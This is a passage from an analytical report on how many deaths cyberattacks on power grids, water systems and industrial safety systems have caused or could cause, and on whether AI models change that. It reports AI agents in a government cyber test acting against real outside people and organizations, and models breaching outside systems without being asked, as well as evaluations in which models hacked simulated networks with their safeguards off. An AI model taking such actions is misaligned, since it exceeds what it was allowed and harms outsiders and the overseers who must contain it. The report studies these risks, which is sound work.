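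The estimate is uncertain because it depends on two days in one city. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in non-accidental deaths is 12% to 41%. But Anderson and Bell found no sign that the blackout had just brought deaths forward by a few days, since the risk of death stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August.

The power went out on a day when temperatures were in the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32°C), according to the NYC Health Department. Anderson and Bell adjusted for weather, which should remove deaths that the heat would have caused anyway. The adjustment can't show how many people died because they lost air conditioning in the heat. Those deaths belong in the blackout's total, but the same blackout on a cool day might not have caused them.

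Heat may not have been the main danger, though. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* (Yamasaki and colleagues, 2024) points out that the New York blackout began towards evening, when it was cooler, and that people were out and about. Rescuers had to free people from 800 lifts. The study covered a 2019 outage around Tokyo after a typhoon, and reported that the outage had little effect on mortality. But Konstantinoudis and Riou cite the same study for an 11% rise in deaths in the first three days, so it is unclear what the Tokyo outage adds to the evidence.

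#### Texas, 2021

The Texas blackout of February 2021 lasted longer, and its death toll is much harder to interpret because the blackout happened during a winter storm. The grid operator cut power to millions of people, many of whom had no reliable supply for several days.

The state's final official count was 246 deaths (Svitek, *Texas Tribune*, 2022). Officials searched death certificates and special reporting forms, and checked deaths they had heard about informally. They classified 148 deaths as directly related to the storm, 92 as indirectly related and six as possibly related. According to Insurance Journal's *Texas Officials Revise Death Count of 2021 Winter Storm to 246* (2022), 161 people died from the cold, 25 from existing illnesses that worsened (for instance, because they could not get dialysis or oxygen), 22 because of dangerous roads and 19 from carbon monoxide.

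This is a count of deaths from the storm, not from the blackout. Many of the road deaths would probably have happened even if the power had stayed on. Some of the people who died of cold would have lived if their heating had worked, but the official categories don't show how many.

BuzzFeed News estimated a much higher toll from federal mortality data. Its best estimate, which KUT (2021) reported, was 702 excess deaths in the week ending 20 February alone, with a range of 426 to 978. Such an estimate can include deaths that nobody reported as related to the storm, such as a heart attack in a cold house. It also includes deaths from the weather itself. The pandemic made the normal number of deaths harder to estimate.

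BuzzFeed's comparison with neighbouring states is some evidence that the outages contributed to the deaths. The storm hit those states hard too, but they had no widespread blackouts and no similar spike in deaths. However, those states may have been better prepared for the cold.

*Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025) compared Texas nursing homes that reported losing power or water with those that did not. It followed 45,439 long-term residents of 1,174 homes, 231 of which reported such outages. Mortality was falling in both groups because of COVID-19 vaccines, but it fell less in the homes with outages, by 0.13 percentage points a week (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.23). With about 8,000 residents in those homes, this would mean around 40 additional deaths over the four weeks studied.

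The difference was not statistically significant in homes that lost only power, and was largest, at 0.60 points, in homes that lost both power and water. The study leaves out the week of the storm and the week after, so it would not count anyone who died quickly when equipment or heating failed. If vaccines happened to reduce mortality faster in the homes without outages, the difference would wrongly appear to come from the outages.

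After Hurricane Irma struck Florida in 2017, residents of nursing homes that lost power were about 25% more likely to die within a week, and about 10% more likely to die within 30 days, than residents of homes that kept power (Skarha et al., 2021, *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*). But the homes that lost power may also have been nearer the worst of the hurricane, so the storm itself may explain some of the difference.

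### How large an outage would have to be

Dividing the excess deaths in each blackout by the person-hours without power gives an estimate of r. The table's figure for Texas is based on a guess that ten million people lost power for an average of two days. If the true number of person-hours was half that, the risk per hour was twice as high.

| Blackout | People and average duration | Extra deaths | Deaths per million person-hours |
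|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | 45 million, 10 hours | 167 (28–300) | 0.37 (0.06–0.67) |
| New York City, 2003 | 8 million, 24 hours | about 90 | 0.47 |
| Texas, 2021, official count | 10 million, 48 hours (assumed) | 246 | 0.51 |
| Texas, 2021, excess deaths | 10 million, 48 hours (assumed) | 702 (426–978) | 1.46 (0.89–2.04) |

The estimates for Spain and New York are close. The New York rate is about 11 additional deaths per million people for each day without power. The Texas rate based on excess deaths is three times as high, but it includes the effects of the storm, so it probably overstates the effect of a blackout alone, even in cold weather.

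An outage must cause at least 51 deaths to exceed the casualty threshold. Dividing 51 by each death rate gives the person-hours of outage needed, and dividing the person-hours by the outage's length in hours gives the number of people it would have to affect.

| Rate used | Person-hours needed | People, 6 hours | People, 1 day | People, 3 days | People, 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 137 million | 23 million | 5.7 million | 1.9 million | 820,000 |
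| New York City | 109 million | 18 million | 4.5 million | 1.5 million | 650,000 |
| Texas, excess deaths | 35 million | 5.8 million | 1.5 million | 480,000 | 210,000 |

The Ukrainian attacks were far smaller. Even if the 2015 attack cut power to 560,000 people for the full six hours, the total was about 3.4 million person-hours without power. At the New York rate, that would cause one or two deaths, and the attack would have had to be about 30 times larger to cause 51. The same calculation gives about 0.1 deaths for Kyiv in 2016. For Lviv, it gives about two deaths, assuming that 100,000 people lost their heating for two days and that losing heat is as dangerous as losing power.

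If the attackers had cut off heat to half a million people in Poland, deaths would have reached 51 after about three days at the Texas rate and nine days at the New York rate. These figures are even rougher, because people who lose their heating but still have electricity can use electric heaters. However, engineers would have had less time to restore the heat safely because of the snowstorms.

President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russian air strikes had left over a million people in Kyiv without electricity for days in January 2026, and more than 4,000 apartment buildings without heating (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2026). One resident quoted by DW said her flat had been at 13 or 14°C for five days. If a million people were without power for three days, they lost 72 million person-hours of electricity, about 20 times the highest estimate for the 2015 cyberattack. The formula gives about 34 deaths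 at the New York rate and 105 at the Texas rate. It may therefore have taken months of missile and drone attacks to cause an outage roughly large enough to exceed the threshold.

The formula treats every hour as equally dangerous, which is its main weakness. A home cools slowly, batteries run down and generators run out of fuel, so the third day of a winter blackout is probably worse than the first. The table may therefore overstate the number of people needed for long outages and understate it for short ones. The size of an outage may also matter, because patients in a small one can go to a nearby hospital that still has power, while a national blackout can disrupt telephones, transport and ambulances everywhere.

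At the lower end of the Spanish estimate's uncertainty interval, a one-day outage would have to affect about 34 million people to kill 51. Counting serious injuries, which none of these mortality studies measured, would reduce the size of outage needed to reach the threshold.

Much larger attacks exist only in scenarios. Public interest in them grew in November 2026 after a run of technology failures at American companies and government agencies, although officials found no evidence that the failures were malicious or connected (Skinner, 2026, *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*). One of the best-known scenarios is *Business Blackout*, which the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies published in 2015. It assumes that attackers damage 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and cut power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington,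 D.C. Some get power back within 24 hours, but others wait weeks.

The scenario mainly estimates lost economic output, from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, but it also includes a rise in deaths as health and safety systems fail. If the 93 million people were without power for an average of one day, the formula would give about 830 deaths at the Spanish rate and 1,050 at the New York rate. Even the lower end of the Spanish interval would give about 140. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the attackers can damage so many generators at once. Engineers in Ukraine restored power within hours because they could still operate most of the equipment by hand, which they could not have done with wrecked generators.

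## Attacks on water and industrial safety systems

Unlike a power cut, an attack on a waterworks or a chemical plant could injure people directly, by overdosing the water with a chemical or letting pressure build until equipment bursts. No deaths or injuries are recorded from the attacks in this section. Most caused nothing worse than a sewage spill, a flood or a few hours without water pressure. The most dangerous, a 2017 attack on the safety equipment of a Saudi petrochemical plant, might have killed many people at once if it had succeeded.

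### What stands between a hacked controller and the public

Waterworks add small doses of chemicals to the water, such as chlorine to kill germs. A programmable logic controller (PLC), which is a small industrial computer, runs the pumps and valves according to settings that staff enter on a screen. An attacker who changes a setting has changed only an instruction. The chemical still has to come out of a pump, and the highest concentration the pump can produce is

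c = s × q / Q

Here s is the strength of the stored chemical, q is the pump's maximum rate and Q is the flow of water. If the pump normally runs at a quarter of its maximum rate, it can't deliver more than four times the normal dose at the same flow, whatever number an attacker enters.

Dilution reduces the dose further. If a pump overdoses the water for an hour, and the water mixes fully in a tank that holds a day's supply, the excess falls to about 4% of its original level. Water often takes hours to reach people's taps from the plant. In that time an instrument may trigger an alarm, or staff may test a sample and switch the pump off by hand.

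Pump limits and dilution offer little protection if an attacker shuts off the chlorine instead. Whether anyone then falls ill depends mostly on which germs are in the source water. A loss of pressure can also let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), by the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

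An alarm adds protection against a hacked controller only if it does not depend on that controller. In July 2026, American agencies including the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) updated a joint advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*. They reported that attackers had disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without the operators knowing. At one site, the controller continued its ordinary work, but the attackers had overridden the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. A chlorine meter with its own alarm would still work during such an attack, and a worker could still check the chlorine level with a test kit.

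### Water and dam incidents before 2026

The best-documented early case is an attack on the sewage system in Maroochy Shire, Australia. Vitek Boden had worked for the contractor that installed the system's controls, and the council had turned him down for a job. Between February and April 2000, he repeatedly sent false radio commands to the pumping stations. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel. The spill killed marine life, but there are no recorded human casualties. A court sentenced Boden to two years in prison. Exactly which faults he caused is less certain, because the control system was new and engineers at first attributed the failures to ordinary startup problems.

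The best-known suspected attempt to poison a water supply may not have been an attack. On 5 February 2021, an operator in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that makes water less acidic, rise more than a hundredfold. He changed it back at once, and nobody was hurt. Three days later, the county sheriff announced that a hacker had raised the setting. He added that the water would have taken more than a day to reach the city's 15,000 residents and that other checks would have caught the change.

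In 2023 Al Braithwaite, the former city manager, called the Oldsmar incident a non-event and said that the employee praised for catching the change had probably made it himself. The FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. Oldsmar is now poor evidence that anyone has tried to poison an American town through its computers, though these statements don't prove that no hacker was involved.

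A cyberattack hit several Israeli water facilities in April 2020. Yigal Unna, then head of Israel's cyber agency, said it could have put chlorine or other chemicals into the water in the wrong proportions. Israel reported no casualties, and Iran denied responsibility. The attackers' intent is hard to judge because the public evidence about it comes mainly from officials.

In November 2023, hackers calling themselves CyberAv3ngers, whom the American government links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. An alarm alerted staff, who switched to manual control. The water remained safe and nobody was hurt. The group had attacked at least 75 devices of the same Israeli brand and put anti-Israel messages on their screens. According to Securonix, a security company, the aim was apparently to show that the group had access, not to cause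 physical harm. Even so, the campaign left fewer than 200 homes in the west of Ireland without water for about two days.

Dams could be more dangerous than waterworks, because a sudden release of water can drown people downstream. In April 2025, hackers opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, western Norway. For about four hours it released roughly 500 litres a second more than intended, or some seven million litres in all. The extra flow was only 2.5% of the 20,000 litres a second the river could carry, and nobody was hurt. The head of Norway's police security service blamed pro-Russian hackers, an accusation the Russian embassy dismissed as unfounded.

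In an earlier case, American prosecutors charged a group of Iranian hackers in 2016 in connection with an attack on a small dam, according to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). The intruder could not have moved the dam's gate because workers had disconnected it for maintenance. Neither case is much help in predicting what would happen at a large dam above a town, where the gates' design and the warning given to residents would matter far more than they did in Bremanger.

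### The American water attacks of 2026

Attacks on American waterworks became much more common in 2026, after war broke out with Iran on 28 February. In the last week of July, attackers struck more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota, and utilities in at least seven states reported incidents to the FBI. CBS News, citing unnamed sources, later raised the number of states in *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. CISA said in August that it had seen attackers target more than 100 internet-connected systems during July. SecureWorld reported these as utilities in *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone* (2026), but one utility can have several systems, and attackers do not disrupt every system they target.

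The attackers changed passwords and network addresses, which locked operators out of their equipment. Some places lost pressure and others flooded. According to the FBI and EPA, the harm to a utility depended partly on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could take over by hand.

The attack shut down the well and treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, and residents temporarily had to rely on the water tower, Fortune (2026) reported. Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, kept its water system running throughout. Officials in both cities said water quality was unaffected. According to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, IT staff at the attacked plants prevented major risks to public health by quickly isolating the affected systems.

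A utility in Clayton County, Georgia, came closer to a public health problem. One of its pumping stations failed at about 1 a.m. on 27 July, and some customers had little or no water until crews restored pressure three hours later. The utility told people to boil their water until tests the next day showed it was safe. No other consequences are known. The utility later said that unauthorized cyber activity "may have caused or contributed to" the failure, according to WABE's *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies*.

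Nationally, officials reported no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, a summary from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. There are no recorded deaths or injuries. The lack of recorded harm is fairly good evidence against poisoning, which would have made people ill quickly, but weaker evidence against a few extra stomach infections, which doctors seldom trace to their source.

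The identity of the July attackers is also uncertain. American intelligence officials thought Iran was probably behind the attacks in Minnesota but had not reached a firm conclusion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). President Donald Trump instead blamed Minnesota's government, while the state's governor, Tim Walz, blamed both Iran and Trump.

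The attackers used simple methods, and many of the controllers had weak passwords or none. About 50,000 American water plants serve homes year-round, and many of the smaller ones rely on outside contractors to set up their equipment. When a contractor gives all its customers similar settings, an attacker who gets into one can often get into the others. This makes it easier to disrupt many towns at once, though poisoning their water would still require getting past each plant's physical protections.

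More worryingly, attackers have begun to interfere with safety functions. On 30 November, Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) described how the group behind the Aliquippa attack had moved from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls at American and British utilities. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. Interfering with safety controls removes one of the protections that kept earlier attacks harmless, but it doesn't prove an intention to kill, because the controls protect pumps and tanks as well as people.

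### What contaminated water can do

No known cyberattack on a water supply has caused an outbreak, so estimates of the possible toll have to be based on accidents. Two of the best studied happened in Walkerton, a Canadian town of about 4,800 people, and in Milwaukee, where the waterworks served about 800,000.

| | Walkerton, Ontario, 2000 | Milwaukee, Wisconsin, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination began | about 12 May | about 23 March |
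| Officials told people to boil water | 21 May | 7 April |
| People who fell ill | about 2,300 | about 403,000 (estimate) |
| People admitted to hospital | 65 | about 4,400 (estimate) |
| Deaths | 7 | about 50 more than expected over two years |

In Walkerton, heavy rain washed bacteria from cattle manure into a well. The operators had been adding too little chlorine and recording false readings. A laboratory told the utility on 17 May that its samples were contaminated, but the manager hid the result and, when health officials asked two days later, assured them that the water was safe. The public inquiry found that prompt disclosure would have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses, and that continuous monitors for chlorine and cloudiness would have prevented the outbreak.

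An attacker could use a hacked display to mislead officials, much as the manager did, but couldn't put manure in a well remotely. To repeat Walkerton, the attacker would have to stop the chlorine when dangerous germs happened to be in the source water, and keep anyone from noticing for days.

The Milwaukee outbreak took about two weeks to detect, even though nobody concealed the contamination. The parasite *Cryptosporidium*, which survives ordinary chlorination, got through the filters at one of the city's two treatment plants. The treated water became cloudier but still met the standards of the time. When the health department learned of the outbreak on 5 April, many people were already off work with diarrhoea.

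The estimate of 403,000 illnesses comes from a telephone survey, and Paul Hunter and Qutub Syed have argued that such surveys can greatly exaggerate the size of an outbreak because people misremember when they were ill. The deaths are better documented. Neil Hoxie and colleagues found 54 death certificates that mentioned the infection in the two years after the outbreak, compared with four in the two years before. AIDS, which had no effective treatment at the time, was the underlying cause of 85% of the 54 deaths. Many of these patients would have died within a few years without the infection, so it often hastened death, as ransomware may do in hospitals.

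The difference of 50 deaths is one too few to exceed the casualty threshold. But Milwaukee would far exceed it if a court counted even a small fraction of the thousands of hospital patients as seriously injured. Walkerton might also qualify based on its 65 hospital patients, though only 27 people developed the outbreak's most serious complication, a form of kidney failure.

The death rates in Walkerton and Milwaukee give a rough idea of how large an outbreak would have to be for deaths alone to exceed the threshold. About one in 690 Walkerton residents died, so a similar outbreak would have to reach about 35,000 people to kill 51. At Milwaukee's rate of one in 16,000, it would have to reach about 800,000. The rates differ so much because the germs and the people most at risk were different, and an attacker would not control either factor.

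Chemical accidents more closely resemble the attack feared in Oldsmar. In 1992, a fault in the fluoride equipment at Hooper Bay, a village in Alaska, poisoned an estimated 296 people, one of whom died. Victims of chemical poisoning usually fall ill within hours, so a utility has a better chance of stopping the supply early, though it still has to act. In 1988, a delivery driver put 20 tonnes of aluminium sulphate into the wrong tank at a treatment works near Camelford, in south-west England, contaminating water for up to 20,000 people. The water authority took more than two weeks to tell the public what had happened, and experts still disagree about the lasting effects on health.

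### The Saudi petrochemical plant

Petrochemical plants contain flammable liquids and toxic gases under pressure, so an accident can kill within seconds. A plant normally has one set of computers that runs the process and another, called a safety instrumented system, that shuts equipment down when conditions become dangerous, such as when the temperature or pressure is too high. Engineers keep the two separate so that a single fault can't disable both.

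They estimate the risk of an accident by multiplying the chances that each protection fails:

F = f × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

F is the expected number of accidents a year, and f is how many times a year the process goes dangerously wrong. The other terms are the chances that the operators, the safety system and the relief valves each fail to deal with it. If the process goes wrong once in ten years and the chances of failure are 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the plant would have an accident about once in ten million years.

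If an attacker secretly disables the safety system, p₂ becomes 1 and the accident rate rises a thousandfold, to once in 10,000 years. An accident is still unlikely in any one year. If the attacker also causes the dangerous condition and hides it from the operators, only the relief valves are left, and the chance of an accident on that occasion is 1 in 100. These figures are invented, and real relief valves do not protect against every kind of accident, but they show that disabling a safety system greatly increases the risk of a disaster without being enough by itself to cause one.

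In June 2017, part of a petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia shut down unexpectedly, and staff blamed a technical fault. It happened again on 4 August. This time investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, built to tamper with the plant's Schneider Electric safety controllers. The attackers had made a mistake that caused a fault, and the controllers responded by shutting the equipment down safely. Nobody was hurt. If the software had worked as intended, the plant might have kept running without anyone knowing that the attackers could disable its safety system.

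Accidents elsewhere suggest what might have followed. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 people and injured about 180, so it could have exceeded the threshold through injuries. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people. Equipment that should have cooled, neutralized or burned off the gas was out of service or inadequate. A much smaller accident than Bhopal could injure more than 50 people, though the Saudi site might not have had the crowded housing and exceptionally toxic chemical that made Bhopal so deadly. Investigators could also identify the individual victims of an explosion, whereas the victims of a blackout or a hospital outage may be detectable only in statistics.

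American prosecutors blame Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute, for the attack. In an indictment made public in 2022, they alleged that the attackers had designed the software to let the plant run unsafely while it appeared normal, which would have let them damage it and injure people nearby. Gladkikh has not stood trial, so no court has tested these allegations.

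How the attackers meant to use that ability is less clear. The security company FireEye, which investigated the attack, argued that they wanted to cause physical damage because they kept trying to control the safety system even though they already had enough access to shut the plant down. But investigators did not publicly identify a final command to cause an explosion or a gas release. The attackers may have been preparing an option for a later crisis, or testing their software on a real plant. FireEye's argument is good evidence that they wanted to be able to cause physical damage, but not that they had decided to do so in August 2017.

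## Why tolls have stayed low and whether AI changes that

The attackers at the Saudi petrochemical plant failed because of an error in their own software. Such errors are one reason investigators have linked so few deaths to cyberattacks. Most attackers may also not have wanted to kill, staff have often kept essential services going by hand, and some deaths have probably gone uncounted. AI could weaken some of these protections much more than others, because a model can supply skill that an attacker lacks but can't stop a worker from closing a valve by hand.

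### Thomas Rid's argument

The best-known case for expecting few deaths comes from the political scientist Thomas Rid. In his article *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), he followed the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz in defining an act of war as potentially lethal, a means to an end, and political in purpose. Rid argued that no known cyberattack met all three conditions and that none had killed anyone. He classed what people called cyberwar as sabotage, espionage or subversion.

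In a 2013 book with the same title, Rid gave a reason to expect this to last. Unlike a bomb, computer code carries no explosive, so it can hurt people only through a machine that could already hurt them, such as a train or a tank of pressurized gas. Rid also thought that hacking could make conflict less violent, because a state that can break equipment remotely doesn't have to bomb it. The standard example is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010.

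Critics mostly attacked the definition, with arguments that could hold even if cyberattacks never killed anyone. John Stone's *Cyber War Will Take Place!* (2013) argued that an act of war need not kill anyone, since an air force that destroys an empty factory has still used force. Lucas Kello's *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution* (2013) argued that a focus on violence overlooks serious economic and social harm.

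The evidence from hospitals is a better objection to Rid's reasoning about force. A patient whose test result comes late can die of an illness without any machine releasing force. The danger there depends on how much people rely on a computer rather than how much energy the equipment holds. Rid's claim that no attack had killed anyone was reasonable in 2012, but the Minnesota team's mortality estimates now count against it. His reasoning applies much better to power stations and chemical plants.

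### Competing explanations

Criminals attack for money, and a death attracts the police. The gang behind the Düsseldorf attack gave up its decryption key when it learned it had hit a hospital. The gang that attacked Ireland's health service in 2021 also handed over a key without payment, though it still threatened to publish patients' data. But hospitals are also likely to pay, because they fear for their patients. American agencies reported in February 2024 that, after police action against the ALPHV ransomware gang, its administrator had encouraged affiliates to attack hospitals. The profit motive explains why criminals don't try to kill patients, but it doesn't explain why their attacks so seldom kill by accident.

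States also have reason to avoid lethal attacks, which could provoke military retaliation and would use up access that might be more valuable in a later war. Hostile states were behind three quarters of cyberattacks on British critical infrastructure over the past year, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dealt with 200 incidents affecting that infrastructure and the organizations supporting it between January and May 2026, Computer Weekly reported. None of these incidents is known to have caused mass casualties, which could be because states held back or because the hackers were mainly spying.

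Ukraine is the case where restraint least plausibly explains the low death toll from cyberattacks. Russia has bombed the country's power stations since 2022, leaving civilians without heating in winter, so concern for civilians can't explain why its hackers caused only short blackouts. Missiles were probably more dependable, since an intrusion can take months to prepare and still fail when needed.

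Attacks on physical equipment also need rare expertise. The attackers have to know which valve or breaker matters, when to operate it, and how the plant's other protections will respond. Joe Slowik, then at the security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the hackers who blacked out part of Kyiv in 2016 had intended far more than an hour's outage. They also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. By Slowik's account, the plan relied on engineers restoring power by hand, which might have wrecked equipment without the relays' protection. The relay attack failed because the hackers had entered the relays' network addresses wrongly.

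Manual work has been the most visible protection. Staff working by hand restored power in Ukraine and kept water flowing in Pennsylvania, and hospitals fall back on paper. This works best when the equipment is undamaged, enough staff remember how to do it, and only a few sites need help at once.

Undercounting matters mainly for hospitals and blackouts. Official British data include no cyber incident that caused excess deaths, according to The Record, but two incidents were classed one or more levels lower, as potential clinical harm to more than 50 patients. One of them was probably the Synnovis attack, which the London hospital trust found had contributed to a patient's death. This doesn't necessarily contradict the official data, since one death with several causes may not register as an excess, but anyone relying on those data alone would miss the death. Undercounting can't explain the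 absence of explosions or mass poisonings, because people would notice those.

The table gives some evidence that would help to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals want payment | Gangs avoid hospitals, or release keys quickly when patients are in danger | Gangs choose hospitals because patients are in danger |
| States hold back | Investigators find working destructive tools that a state chose not to use | States attempt destructive attacks that fail |
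| Expertise is rare | Attempts to damage equipment fail through technical mistakes | Attackers with little industrial experience succeed |
| Staff take over by hand | Similar intrusions cause longer outages where staff can't work manually | Outages last equally long with and without manual control |
| Deaths go uncounted | Mortality records show excess deaths that nobody had reported | Complete records show no excess deaths |

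The evidence so far favours different explanations for different targets. In hospitals, deaths have probably occurred without anyone linking them to an attack. At industrial sites, the failures in Saudi Arabia and Kyiv suggest that some attackers wanted to be able to cause damage but lacked the skill. These are only two cases, though, and in both the account of the attackers' aims relies heavily on security companies. Investigators are also more likely to learn of an attack that went wrong than of a tool a state has kept in reserve.

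### What the 2026 tests measured

AI is most likely to affect the supply of expertise, so tests of what models can do are useful evidence, but most of them cover the early steps of an attack. To harm people by attacking a plant, an attacker has to find a flaw in the software, use it to break in, get from the office network to the controls, and send a dangerous command. The alarms, relief valves and staff must then fail to stop it.

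In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that AI could find software flaws and write malicious code, and that criminals and state-linked hackers were already using it. Nobody had yet reported AI carrying out an entire attack without human help. Tests later in the year showed that models could do this in simulations.

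Many of those tests came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates frontier models. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A few months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

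The AI Security Institute also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. One, called Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026 the institute reported that Mythos Preview could not complete it. The model got stuck on the ordinary IT parts, so the failure was little evidence of how well it could manipulate industrial equipment. In later tests it completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show how reliably the model can complete Cooling Tower, since the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

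On 1 December the institute published the results of a harder test, Zero Energy, which is a company network and not a power plant, despite its name. It has stronger security than the earlier company network and no deliberately planted way in (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

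The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against cyber misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore a better measure of the model's ability than of how often it would succeed against a defended company. Detection may matter a great deal. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark from June, models often missed hidden ways in, performed inconsistently, fell for decoy systems and left warning signs for defenders. Newer models have probably overcome some of these weaknesses, but Zero Energy did not test whether they can avoid detection.

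In one of two October tests focused on industrial equipment, the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks, according to Sabin (2026) in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*. Across 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan, three of the models succeeded about 90% of the time, while others that Frenos also considered to be at the frontier succeeded 18% to 32% of the time. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell what explains the gap. Nobody carried out the plans.

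The consultancy Booz Allen went further by letting AI agents control real equipment in an isolated laboratory. The agents met every objective in eight scenarios, according to Townsend (2026) in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. In one, they got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. This is the most direct evidence that AI can supply some of the engineering knowledge that attackers used to lack. But to injure people, an agent would also have to know which movement was dangerous at that plant and get past protections that don't depend on the computers.

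Developers' own risk ratings also measure capability rather than expected deaths. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability at its November launch, and the British institute said its results supported the rating. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model could reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The framework addressed harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, far above the states' casualty threshold. But a model can qualify by demonstrating the ability to hack, without anyone showing how the hack would kill people.

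Models have also acted against real targets. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their models had breached outside systems. That month, the AI Security Institute discovered that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organizations on the internet. Investigators catalogued 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. These events show that a model can attack outsiders without anyone asking it to, but not that it can injure dozens of people, because breaking into a computer does not by itself hurt anyone.

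### Which limits AI could loosen

A simple calculation shows why breaking into more systems could matter even if AI were no better at causing accidents:

H = N × a × b × c

- H is the expected number of harmful accidents.
- N is the number of sites that attackers target.
- a is the chance that they reach a site's controls.
- b is the chance that they then create a dangerous condition and not just a nuisance.
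- c is the chance that staff and physical protections fail to stop it.

AI could make an accident more likely by helping attackers reach more control systems, even if they became no better at causing harm once they had access. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers target 1,000 sites, reach the controls at one in ten, create a dangerous condition at one in a hundred of those, and overcome the remaining protections one time in ten. The expected number of accidents is 0.1. If AI let them target 10,000 sites and reach the controls at half of them, the expected number would rise to five, with the last two rates unchanged. This calculation ignores the fact that attackers who want the greatest effect would choose their targets.

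The value of b depends on expertise. AI already seems able to explain unfamiliar controllers. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported tests in which Anthropic's Claude could help hackers plan attacks on controllers that water utilities use. Knowledge of a particular site is harder to obtain, but AI could help there too. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that an AI inside an industrial network could map it quietly for as long as it took. It might also interpret stolen manuals and engineering drawings much faster than a person.

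Some of the information an attacker needs may not be in any document, such as which valve sticks or which safety device a contractor has bypassed. The attacker can experiment on the working plant, but each mistake may trigger an alarm or a shutdown, as in Saudi Arabia. The makers of Stuxnet reportedly tested it on replicas of the Iranian centrifuges. An AI model could test an attack in a simulation, but the simulation would have to match the real plant closely. Experiments on a real plant could also be dangerous. Sabin reports that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected commands, so even a failed attack might interrupt an essential service.

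AI would change what attackers want less than what they can do. A ransomware gang with a better model would still want payment, and a government would still fear retaliation. The greater danger is that the tools would reach people without those motives. Until now, most people able to attack industrial equipment have probably worked for states, which have something to lose. If a small group that wanted to kill could get the same skill from a model, states' restraint and criminals' greed would no longer offer much protection. Fear of retaliation and desire for payment might not restrain an unsupervised model either.

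Manual control should hold up better, because no amount of hacking skill lets a model operate a hand valve that has no connection to a computer. But an attack on hundreds of sites at once could leave too few engineers and contractors to help each one. A model could also plan for the operators' recovery effort, as Slowik believes the hackers did in Kyiv. AI would not make missed deaths easier to find, so if it led to more attacks on hospitals, deaths might rise considerably before confirmed cases did.

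### Faster repair

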